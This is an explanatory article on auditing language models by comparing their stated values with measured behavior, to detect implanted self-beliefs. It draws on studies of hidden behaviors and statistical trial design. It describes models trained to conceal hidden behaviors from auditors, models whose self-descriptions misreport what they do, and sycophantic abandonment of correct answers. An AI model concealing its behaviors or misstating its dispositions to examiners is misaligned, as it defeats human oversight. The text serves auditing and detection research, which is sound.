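# Checking a language model's stated values against its behavior to detect implanted self-beliefs

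## What the check compares and why it is needed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. When asked about itself, it might answer that it values honesty, is careful, and would refuse to help with a burglary. The check measures how well these stated values agree with a count of what the model did across many situations. It is needed because a model's account of itself comes from its training. Whoever controls the training can shape that account, and it may be wrong.

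Economists have long drawn the same contrast in people, between stated preferences (what someone reports preferring) and revealed preferences (what their choices imply). Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied it to language models. One of their prompts asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, yes or no. In separate prompts, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room, and the model must fill in "she" or "he". Across 23 sets of this kind, GPT-4.1's probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 0.37 between the general question and the concrete cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's shifted by about 0.36. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a similar gap in 24 models, which rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time.

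These figures are easy to overinterpret. Agreement that language models *should* avoid stereotypes is not a claim that the model does avoid them. A self-rating rescaled to a percentage is also not a prediction of how often a model will behave a certain way, so part of the 12-point gap in altruism could come from the scale.

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of scale. It tests, for example, whether the models that describe themselves as more cautious also strike people as more cautious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical chatbot habits and had 151 people rate samples of the same models' writing. The correlation between self-description and human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement in ordering and 0 is none, averaged 0.09 over five traits. Human raters and AI judges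 agreed with each other at 0.51, so the writing did differ in ways that raters could detect. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it far more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

### How a statement and a behavior come apart

Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, they adjust it on a much smaller, chosen set of example conversations, and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Post-training shapes how the model handles requests and supplies much of what it says about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in text from both phases. It was absent from the Pile, an older pretraining collection, and occurred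 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in Dolma, a newer one. It occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations chosen for the open model OLMo 2.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to think and act, that it inevitably shapes Claude's "personality, identity, and self-perception". The document also warns that imperfect training may leave models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that they may not be aware of.

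Ordinary training does little to make a model's description of itself match its behavior. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, attribute this to scoring answers one prompt at a time. A model can learn to give a plausible account of how it treats requests for discriminatory text, even if that account doesn't predict what it does when it receives such a request in another context. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct states that it will not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then complies when a user asks for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored.

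In the same work, Pres and colleagues give a cleaner demonstration with imaginary coins. They trained a model to produce strings of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own hidden bias. For half the coins, they also trained it to state the bias. From training on flips alone, the model learned to flip 40 of the other coins but not to state their biases accurately. Its stated biases for those 40 predicted its own flips with an R² of −0.23, which is worse than guessing the average bias every time.

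A model's stated values and its behavior can also be trained separately, so someone could deliberately train a model to say one thing and do another. When Pres and colleagues updated mainly the model's descriptions of its refusals, a second model using those descriptions could write requests that the first model refused 92% of the time, up from 36%. When they updated mainly the behavior, the failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the model's descriptions still predicted its refusals poorly.

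A model does not see its own training. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, but leaves no record of the examples used. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) adds that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The paper also suggests that a rate, such as giving way in a third of disputes, exists only across many runs of the network, so a model asked about it in a single run may have nothing to read it from. The paper presents this as an interpretation of its results. Some models can still describe a behavior they learned purely from examples, an ability known as behavioral self-awareness.

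### The terms

A *self-report* is what a model says about its own values, goals or behavior when asked, such as "my answers tend to be long". A *stated value* is a self-report about what the model cares about or would choose, such as "I would rather admit ignorance than guess". A *track record* is a measure of how often the model did particular things across many situations, collected without asking it about itself. For example, the model may have guessed at 40 of 200 questions it could not answer.

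*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, a bank might train a general model on a few thousand of its own customer letters. Changing all the weights takes a lot of computing resources, so people often train a *LoRA adapter* instead, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so experimenters can put several adapters on the same model in turn and compare them.

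Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models to hold beliefs about themselves. They trained each adapter on about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from a single belief, for example that the speaker is incapable, or capable, or unlovable. The result is an *implanted self-belief*, a belief, true or false, that a model holds about itself because someone deliberately trained it in. The "incapable" belief was measurably false, because the incapable and capable versions got about equally many factual questions right when they had to answer. When they were allowed to say "I don't know", the incapable version did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one on questions that both had answered correctly.

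Wu and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, for a pattern of responses that works as a belief would, and make no claim about experience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs, and a model drilled on one stock sentence about itself would be a fair example. Wu and colleagues' evidence for belief is that training also changed answers to kinds of question absent from the training material. In ten models, these answers shifted toward the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points. The functional sense is enough for the check, which uses only what a model says and does.

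A *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known behavior so that they can test whether detection methods find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it when asked.

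### An invented example, and who examines it

The following example is invented and will be used again later. A model says, "I keep a correct answer when a user pushes back," and the people examining it don't know how it came to say this. Suppose that in many conversations the model answers correctly and the user then objects without giving a good reason. In 30 out of 100 such cases, the model abandons its correct answer.

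The model and its numbers are made up, but the test is real. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models drop a correct answer to an exam question under pushback in each subject. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to predict its own rate from a description of the situation, it gave 0% for every subject, although its measured rate varied by subject.

Two kinds of examiner might test the claim. One is an outside auditor, either a person or another AI system, who can start thousands of fresh conversations with the model, ask other models the same questions, and sometimes inspect the weights or the training data. But what the model says about itself may be worthless as evidence, as with the AuditBench models that do not confess.

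The other examiner is the model itself, reasoning about whether its beliefs about itself are true. This would be useful because Anthropic asks Claude to try to predict its own behavior accurately when someone requests it. But a model ordinarily has no memory of its other conversations, so it cannot count how often it gave way in them. Someone has to give it the record or a way to run tests on copies of itself. Even then, the model would be examining a belief it holds. In Wu and colleagues' questionnaire, models chose among prepared replies, and the implanted beliefs shifted their choices about what a person notices and remembers by 8 to 21 points and about why an event happened by 10 to 24 points. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. Still, a model reading its own record has to notice what it did and explain why, and a model with an implanted belief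 might do both in ways that support the belief.

### Truth and origin

Comparing the invented model's statement with its record directly tests only whether its belief about itself is true, not whether someone implanted it. A developer might have trained the model to stand its ground and also to say that it does, in which case the belief would be implanted and true. If the developer trained it only to say so, the belief would be implanted and, because the model gave in 30 times out of 100, false. The model might also have picked up the claim from general talk about what good assistants do, without anyone intending it. Giving in 30 times out of 100 is evidence against the claim however the model came to make it, but does not show which of these origins is the real one.

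An implanted belief also doesn't reliably produce a mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does. Sometimes the belief changes the behavior to match. If Wu and colleagues' incapable models reported that they often decline to answer, their records would confirm it, because the belief itself makes them say "I don't know". In other cases, self-reports change but behavior barely does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to take on an agreeable persona. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to give in to a user's contrary opinion hardly changed. Because this was done by prompting, without training, it shows only that self-reports and behavior can diverge. A mismatch is therefore only probabilistic evidence of a belief's origin, and its strength depends on how much more often one would expect it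 from models with an implanted belief than from models without one.

The direct evidence of where a model's self-descriptions came from is in its training material. Šekrst could trace the origin of OLMo 2's stock self-descriptions because the developers published the training text and intermediate versions of the model. Outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models, so they instead compare a model's stated values with its behavior.

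### The steps in order

1. *Fix the claim.* "I keep a correct answer" has to become something that could turn out false. The examiner decides which questions count, what pushback consists of, what "keep" means if the model wavers and then returns to its answer, and how many surrenders the claim can survive. All this comes before anyone looks at the results, since a vague claim will fit almost any record.

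2. *Collect the record.* The examiner puts the model in the situation many times, varies the details, and counts. Each trial needs a fresh conversation with no mention of the claim. Gu and colleagues warn that when the general question and the concrete case share a chat, the model often tries to stay consistent with what it has just said, and a gap that exists elsewhere can vanish.

3. *Compare with controls.* A self-report can agree with the record without being about this model in particular. So the examiner also asks how often a capable AI assistant in general would give way. When Blandfort and Pawar put that question to Llama-3.3-70B, the answer was again 0%, the same as for itself. A model that says the same of every assistant has shown no special knowledge of its own case, even where the answer happens to be right.

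4. *Test the method on known cases.* Before trusting the procedure on a model with an unknown history, the examiner runs it on model organisms, and on ordinary models with no implant. The implanted models show how often the method catches what is there. The ordinary ones show how often it raises a false alarm, and given how badly self-descriptions track behavior in models nobody has tampered with, false alarms could be common.

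5. *Interpret.* The examiner first says whether the claim about pushback holds, and how precisely the number of trials allows one to say so. A judgment about implanting comes after that and leans on the error rates from the known cases. It also depends on how likely an implant was before the check began: the same 30 surrenders mean more in a model from an unknown source than in one whose training the examiner supervised.

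## Turning a stated value into a testable prediction

"I value honesty" is too vague to test, because a model that praises a bad poem may still value honesty but value kindness more. The statement becomes testable once it names a situation, an action and a rate, as in "When someone shows me a bad poem and asks for my opinion, I will praise it at most 1 time in 10." If the model then praises 6 bad poems out of 10, the claim is almost certainly false.

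In people, broad personality traits predict particular actions only weakly, and psychologists get better predictions from questionnaires whose items each name a target, an action, a context and a time. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two approaches in 11 language models. A typical broad item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Its specific counterpart was about how carefully the model intended to flip cards in a particular game of risk. The researchers varied the sampling settings and system instructions, then checked whether a model's behavior changed with its answers. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items correlated with behavior at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions) and 0.22 for the card game. The broad traits never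 correlated above 0.07 on these tasks.

Part of that agreement came from the model being able to see its own answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty fell only to 0.53, but the one for sycophancy fell to −0.07. The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements, but a model's behavior with the questionnaire in view did not predict its behavior without it. That is a further reason to test a claim in fresh conversations. Even there, a specific claim can be negatively correlated with behavior. On a fourth task, which measured implicit stereotypes, models sorted words *more* stereotypically when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias (−0.59), and separating the conversations did not change this.

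### Five ways to ask

The claim from the earlier example, "I keep a correct answer when a user pushes back", could come out of any of these questions.

| Form | Question about pushback | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Open description | How do you respond when a user disputes something you said? | Free text that someone must interpret |
| Rating scale | From 1 to 5, how well does "I stand by correct answers" describe you? | A degree, with no fixed link to a rate |
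| Choice between two values | Which matters more to you, accuracy or agreeing with the user? | One value ranked above another |
| Choice between two situations | Are you more likely to give way on a history question or an arithmetic question? | One situation ranked above another |
| Predicted rate | Out of 100 objections to a correct answer, after how many would you abandon it? | A number to set against a count |

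An open description lets the model bring up things the examiner hadn't thought of, but its content depends on how much the model writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models from five families, all with fewer than 10 billion weights, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. In the short version, the model could only pick an action. Each action came with a list of values it served, perhaps honesty and courage for one and privacy and independence for the other. A rating algorithm designed for team video games then raised the scores of the values listed for the chosen action. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those closest to its own values, and GPT-4o labeled the values in each. Values that appeared earlier scored higher.

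The short and long versions gave only weakly correlated scores. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments also agreed better with each other than either did with lists of 5. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the scheme had 301 values to score and one model, OLMo 7B, ranked them inconsistently even when asked the same long question repeatedly. Still, an open description seems more useful for finding claims to test than for measuring any one of them.

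Rating scales are easy to administer and allow for degrees, but they have the same problem with units as the altruism scores in the previous section. A model's self-rating of 4 out of 5 for standing firm could correspond to a prediction that it will give way in 5% of cases or in 25%.

Asking a model to choose between two values prevents it from rating everything highly. The options can also be whole characters, such as descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. But the options need labels, and models tend to favor certain labels. *GYROval* (2026) reviews research on this tendency and describes a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers randomized the order of the options.

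The usual remedy for a model's habit of choosing answers by position is to ask every question in both orders. That stops the habit from favoring one value, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that it can also make the habit look like neutrality. If a model always answers "A", it picks honesty over kindness in one order and kindness over honesty in the other. Each value wins half the time, as it would if the model were indifferent and chose at random. Comparing the two answers to each question separates these cases. The model that always answers "A" switches values every time the order changes, whereas a model choosing at random does so about half the time.

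The effect of response order varies by test. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with the order carefully balanced. The remaining effect of position was negligible by a standard statistical measure, although for one group of responses the first position drew 15.6% of the choices, compared with 10% for an even spread.

The last two forms in the table ask directly about behavior. Blandfort and Pawar compared them using nine sets of behavioral tests, scoring each form by how well its answers ranked situations by the model's measured rate of taking an action. Asking the model how many times out of 100 it would take the action in situations like the one described gave a correlation of 0.04. Describing the situation as a conflict between two values, and asking how often the model would put the first one ahead, gave 0.09. Asking in which of two situations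 the model was more likely to take the action gave 0.22, which is still weak but clearly the best of the three.

A likely reason is that choosing between situations doesn't require the model to state an incriminating number about itself, and first-person answers tend to be flattering. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, which gives the model deniability by having it report only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of that behavior's rate. Deniability alone did not help, since these estimates had no correlation with the measured rates.

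The predicted rate is preferable even though it did worst, because the purpose here is to get a claim that behavior can contradict, not an accurate forecast. A choice between situations doesn't specify whether the model gives way in 3% of cases or 30%. If a model predicts 0% and the measured rate is 30%, its behavior contradicts the prediction. The model may simply be bad at expressing itself in percentages, so it makes sense to ask for both the rate and the choice between situations.

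### The same behavior, a different gap

Published gaps between stated and revealed preferences depend heavily on how researchers asked. Gu and colleagues worded each general question in ten ways and took the share of answers favoring a principle, P(a), as the stated preference. The share of choices following that principle in the concrete cases, P(a | context), was the revealed preference. The gap is the absolute difference:

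D = |P(a | context) − P(a)|

If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 10 wordings and follows it in half of the concrete cases, D is 0.4. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives more weight to a shift away from a nearly unanimous statement. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.34 for a fall from 0.7 to 0.3, although D is 0.4 for both. The choice of measure changes the comparison between models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average D, but their average divergences were 0.70 and 0.42, respectively.

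Subject matters too. GPT-4.1's average D was 0.20 for questions about fairness and 0.62 for questions about reciprocity.

Some of Gu and colleagues' items are poor evidence of a false self-report. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve into two. The researchers count the second choice as a deviation, though the general question mentioned only one life. In another set, the general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the concrete cases, the model plays Peter or Kate and picks a date, so neither kind of answer is about the model itself.

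Some models don't commit to a principle even when instructed to answer yes or no. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, although it did make choices in the concrete cases. Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison, so their averages cover only models that committed to a principle.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect of forcing a model to answer. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, the models compared every pair of values in five wordings, and the researchers counted each value's wins. For the revealed ranking, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, some of which cast the model as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind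 the other. The researchers ranked the values from these wins and losses using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings.

They ran the comparison three ways:

- With forced choices in both parts, agreement varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B, ρ was about 0.2.
- With "equal" and "it depends" as extra options in the questions about values only, agreement rose markedly. Llama-3.1-405B reached about 0.7.
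- With the extra options in the dilemmas as well, ρ fell to around zero or below for many models.

The first two comparisons use the same forced choices in the dilemmas, so Llama's rise from 0.2 to 0.7 comes entirely from the questions about values, not from a change in behavior. When those questions allowed it, models answered "equal" or "it depends" 48% to 100% of the time. A model forced to choose between two values it does not rank still gives an answer, and that answer counts as much as a firm one.

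The higher figure, 0.7, describes agreement only on comparisons where the model chose one value over another, because Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values. In the third version, some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few decisions to build a reliable ranking, so the collapse there does not show that models contradict themselves.

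The question format can even hide a trend. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models showed better agreement between stated values and behavior when the questions about values included neutral options (a correlation of 0.58), but not under forced choice (−0.2, compatible with chance).

Forced answers can be informative. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding "Prefer not to answer" rarely moved a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When the models did choose, their answers were similar to their forced ones. The difference from results with "it depends" may come from the wording, since "it depends" is an opinion and "prefer not to answer" is a refusal. A shift of a few points may also matter little to a percentage but be enough to reorder 16 closely ranked values. Either way, the examiner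 does best to offer a neutral option and report how often the model chooses it, because a model that answers "it depends" nine times out of ten has not made a claim that its behavior could contradict.

### Which behavior a preference predicts

Stated preferences sometimes predict behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which entity they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings correlated with those from the pairwise choices at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to, and the models' advice correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations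 were 0.80 to 0.91.

Slama and colleagues also used refusals to test whether stated preferences predict behavior. In the main experiment, they suppressed refusals by having the model begin its reply with a statement that it would comply, and by retrying up to 100 times. They then removed the opening statement and counted how many retries each question took. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities that ranked lower in their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

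The models' preferences did not consistently predict the quality of their work. The models answered reading questions for a user who would donate prize money to a named entity if the answers were correct. When the money went to an entity they preferred, two models were more accurate by less than one percentage point, one was less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

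Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in writing. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of further choices, so the stated preferences were highly coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. AI judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

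Advice about donations closely resembles the original question because the model picks one of two named entities in both. Working harder for a favored cause is a different action, and the models' outputs in both experiments included no statement that they would do so. The poor results for effort therefore show that even a coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't predict effort, not that the rankings were false.

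A model's answer to a question may not match its behavior even when the question is similar to the behavior being tested. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later round to plan for. The predictions still differed from the models' choices, most consistently in how much money the models took for themselves.

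### The claim about pushback

For the invented model, the examiner first specifies the situation, in which the model has answered a factual question correctly and the user objects once without giving a reason. The examiner then defines abandoning the answer as ending the next reply by withdrawing it or giving a different one. Finally, in a fresh conversation, the examiner asks the model how many times out of 100 it would abandon its answer in this situation.

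One answer is not enough, so the examiner uses ten wordings, five to ask how many of 100 correct answers the model would abandon and five to ask how many it would keep. The two numbers should add up to about 100. If the model says it would abandon 5 and keep 60, it has no settled claim to test. If its answers agree and center on 5 abandoned and 95 kept, the claim to test is that it will abandon a correct answer in 5% of cases.

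The examiner can now decide in advance what result would contradict the claim. If the model's true rate of giving way were 5%, it would give way in 11 or more of 100 independent conversations only about once in every 90 such tests, so 11 is a reasonable threshold. Eight would be consistent with the claim, but the 30 in this model's record would contradict it. The examiner also asks the model whether it gives way more readily on history or on arithmetic. A model that picks the right subject but badly understates the rate has some idea of where it is weak, though not of how weak it is there.

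## Collecting a record of behavior

A record that tests the invented model's 5% claim has to come from situations where the model might actually give way to pushback. If every user in the trials doubts that two plus two is four, the model will probably keep its answer every time, and those trials will reveal little about what it does when someone disputes the date of a medieval battle.

The examiner therefore lists the situations the claim covers and draws trials at random from the whole list. Picking only cases where the model seems likely to fail would give a higher failure rate, but that rate would describe only those cases. Here the list contains factual questions from many school subjects and several short objections, some curt and some friendly. A question enters the record only if the model first answers it correctly. A model's answers can also vary from run to run without any pushback.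 To measure how often this happens, the examiner runs separate trials in which the user only asks the model to repeat its answer.

A model's settings can affect its behavior as much as the wording of the questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, as it does by default, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions. With reasoning switched off, it gave harmful answers to 42%, which an examiner who tested only the default setting would have missed.

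The examiner should use the same temperature that users get. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because this can change the rate being measured. Suppose the rate at which a model answers "true" varies by question, spread evenly from a third of the time to always. Its average is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer to each question, and the average rises to 75%.

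### Three kinds of record

Published records differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use and in how much judgment the grading takes. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps) doing everyday tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on personal dilemmas. Contreras collected samples of models' writing for people to rate.

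| | Song and colleagues | Taubenfeld and colleagues | Contreras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 86 everyday tasks | 2,262 dilemmas | 20 requests |
| Runs of each | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Models | 18, with self-reports from 14 | 25 | 25 |
| What the grader records | A label for each of 23 behaviors | Which of two actions the model recommends | Ratings on five traits |
| Grader | An AI judge | An AI judge | 151 people and three AI judges |

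In one of the everyday tasks, a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. A language model simulated the user, answering the agents' questions and requesting up to two revisions. The AI judge then read each log without being told which model had produced it and labeled behaviors such as whether the agent asked questions before its first answer, after it, both or never.

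Song and colleagues collected self-reports by turning each of the 23 behaviors into a multiple-choice question and asking it ten times with the options shuffled. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random picking. Scores ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but with only 23 behaviors each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the ranking of models means little. The measure is also coarse, because a model that says it states its assumptions gets the same credit whether it does so in 51% of tasks or 99%. And a model could beat random picking just by describing a typical assistant.

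The record was fairly stable. When the researchers built a profile of a model from half the tasks and looked for the closest profile built from the other half, that profile belonged to the same model 90% of the time. An unlucky choice of tasks therefore probably does not explain the mismatch with self-reports.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tied each situation more closely to a particular statement. They took items from psychological questionnaires, reworded 155 of them as tendencies in giving advice, and had a language model write 16 dilemmas for each. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that one of the two possible actions in each dilemma counted for the statement and the other against it. They rejected 8% of the dilemmas. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong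 statements, the checkers rejected 87%, so they were paying attention.

The models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings only with advice on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, because a model may reasonably depart from its usual tendency when one option is clearly better. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the rate depends on how tempting the impulsive option was in each dilemma.

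A comparison within each model avoids this problem. It tests whether the model acts more on the statements it agrees with more strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings went with *lower* rates of matching advice. The researchers took these negative trends to mean that self-ratings failed to predict the advice, not that there was a stable inverse relationship an examiner could use. The prompts told the models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, because otherwise they usually hedged. The record therefore describes what the models advise when a user insists on a clear answer.

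Contreras had people rate 300 of the 2,500 writing samples, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Raters often disagreed, which limits how strongly their ratings can correlate with the models' self-descriptions. But guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14 with self-descriptions, so unreliable ratings are a poor explanation for that result. The choice of measure also mattered. Self-descriptions matched people's ratings most closely on wordiness, but self-described wordiness had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

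The dilemmas are the best pattern to follow for the claim about pushback, because each trial tests the exact statement and the grader only has to choose between two outcomes. Everyday tasks are better for finding habits that nobody thought to ask about.

### How many trials

Suppose a model does something in 1% of situations. The chance of not seeing it in one trial is 0.99, and the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

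n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The examiner therefore needs 299 trials. With 100 trials, the examiner would miss the behavior 37% of the time. A behavior with a rate of 0.1% would require 2,995 trials.

The same reasoning shows what a clean record can rule out. If the behavior never occurs in *n* trials, the upper limit on its rate *p*, with 95% confidence, is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this gives

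p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that zero events do not show that a drug is harmless. If a model keeps its answer in all 100 trials, its true rate of changing its answer could still be as high as 3%. After 300 trials without a change, the limit is 1%.

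The invented model's claim allows for a 5% surrender rate, so the examiner has to distinguish that rate from a higher one. Under the plan so far, 11 or more surrenders in 100 trials would contradict the claim. But a model with a true rate of 10%, twice what it claimed, would reach 11 only about 42% of the time. The examiner therefore chooses 400 trials, with a threshold of 31. The chance of rejecting an accurate claim stays about the same, and a model with a true rate of 10% would reach the threshold about 95% of the time.

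### From a count to an interval

In those 400 trials, the model abandons its correct answer 120 times, or 30%. If the trials are independent, the standard error, which describes how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one, is

SE = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.023

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 26% to 34%. If the examiner repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

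However, the trials may not be independent. Suppose they consist of 20 questions in each of 20 subjects. The model may give way more readily in some subjects than in others, as Llama-3.3-70B did. If so, a twentieth history question mostly confirms what the first few showed, and adds less information about the overall rate than a question from a new subject would.

To see how much this matters, suppose the true rates for different subjects have a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points around an average of 30%. One part of the uncertainty then comes from which 20 subjects the examiner happened to draw, and the rest comes from chance within each subject. A single trial has a total variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, of which 0.145² ≈ 0.021 lies between subjects and the remaining 0.189 lies within them:

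SE = √(0.021/20 + 0.189/400) ≈ 0.039

The interval widens to about 22% to 38%. If the examiner spread the same 400 trials over 100 subjects, with four questions each, the interval would be about 25% to 35%. The extra width applies only to a claim about school subjects in general, because the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty to a claim about these 20 alone. Even 22% is far above the claimed 5%.

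Nobody can know in advance how strongly the trials in a group resemble one another. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups on tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted error was about three times the unadjusted one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

The examiner can make this adjustment by resampling whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. The examiner draws 20 subjects at random from the 20 in the record, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall rate. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Kaplan used this method for sets of 30 questions with six wordings each, treating each question as a group because answers to its different wordings are related. He also collected every record twice from the same unchanged model to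 check the intervals. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two records wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Repeated runs of one question form a group too. They help catch occasional behavior. If a model gives way in a tenth of its runs on a question, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it, and ten runs have about a 65% chance. Repeats soon add little to the precision of an estimated overall rate, however. In an example from Miller where the rates for different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the estimate by a third. Four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

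Repeating a question is even less useful when a model behaves consistently. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, the models tested by Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the same action in more than 91% of runs on average. If a model favors each side equally often across dilemmas, 20 runs of one dilemma are worth at most about 1.5 single runs of different dilemmas. An examiner with a limited budget usually learns more by writing new questions.

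### Errors that more trials do not remove

A grader's mistakes can shift the recorded rate no matter how long the record is. Suppose a grader recognizes 90% of real surrenders but also wrongly flags 2% of the answers the model kept. If the true rate is 30%, the recorded rate will be 28.4%, which hardly matters. If the true rate is 1%, the recorded rate will be 2.9%, and most of the recorded surrenders will be false alarms.

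An AI judge's accuracy depends on the task. Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge only had to match advice to one of two actions, and it agreed with them on all 100 examples they checked. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be 3%. Song and colleagues' judge had to choose among several labels for each behavior, and it agreed with the majority of human graders in 83.5% of cases.

Kaplan argues that a grader's constant bias matters little when the same grader scores a model before and after a change, because the bias cancels out. It does not cancel out here, because the examiner compares the record with a number the model stated.

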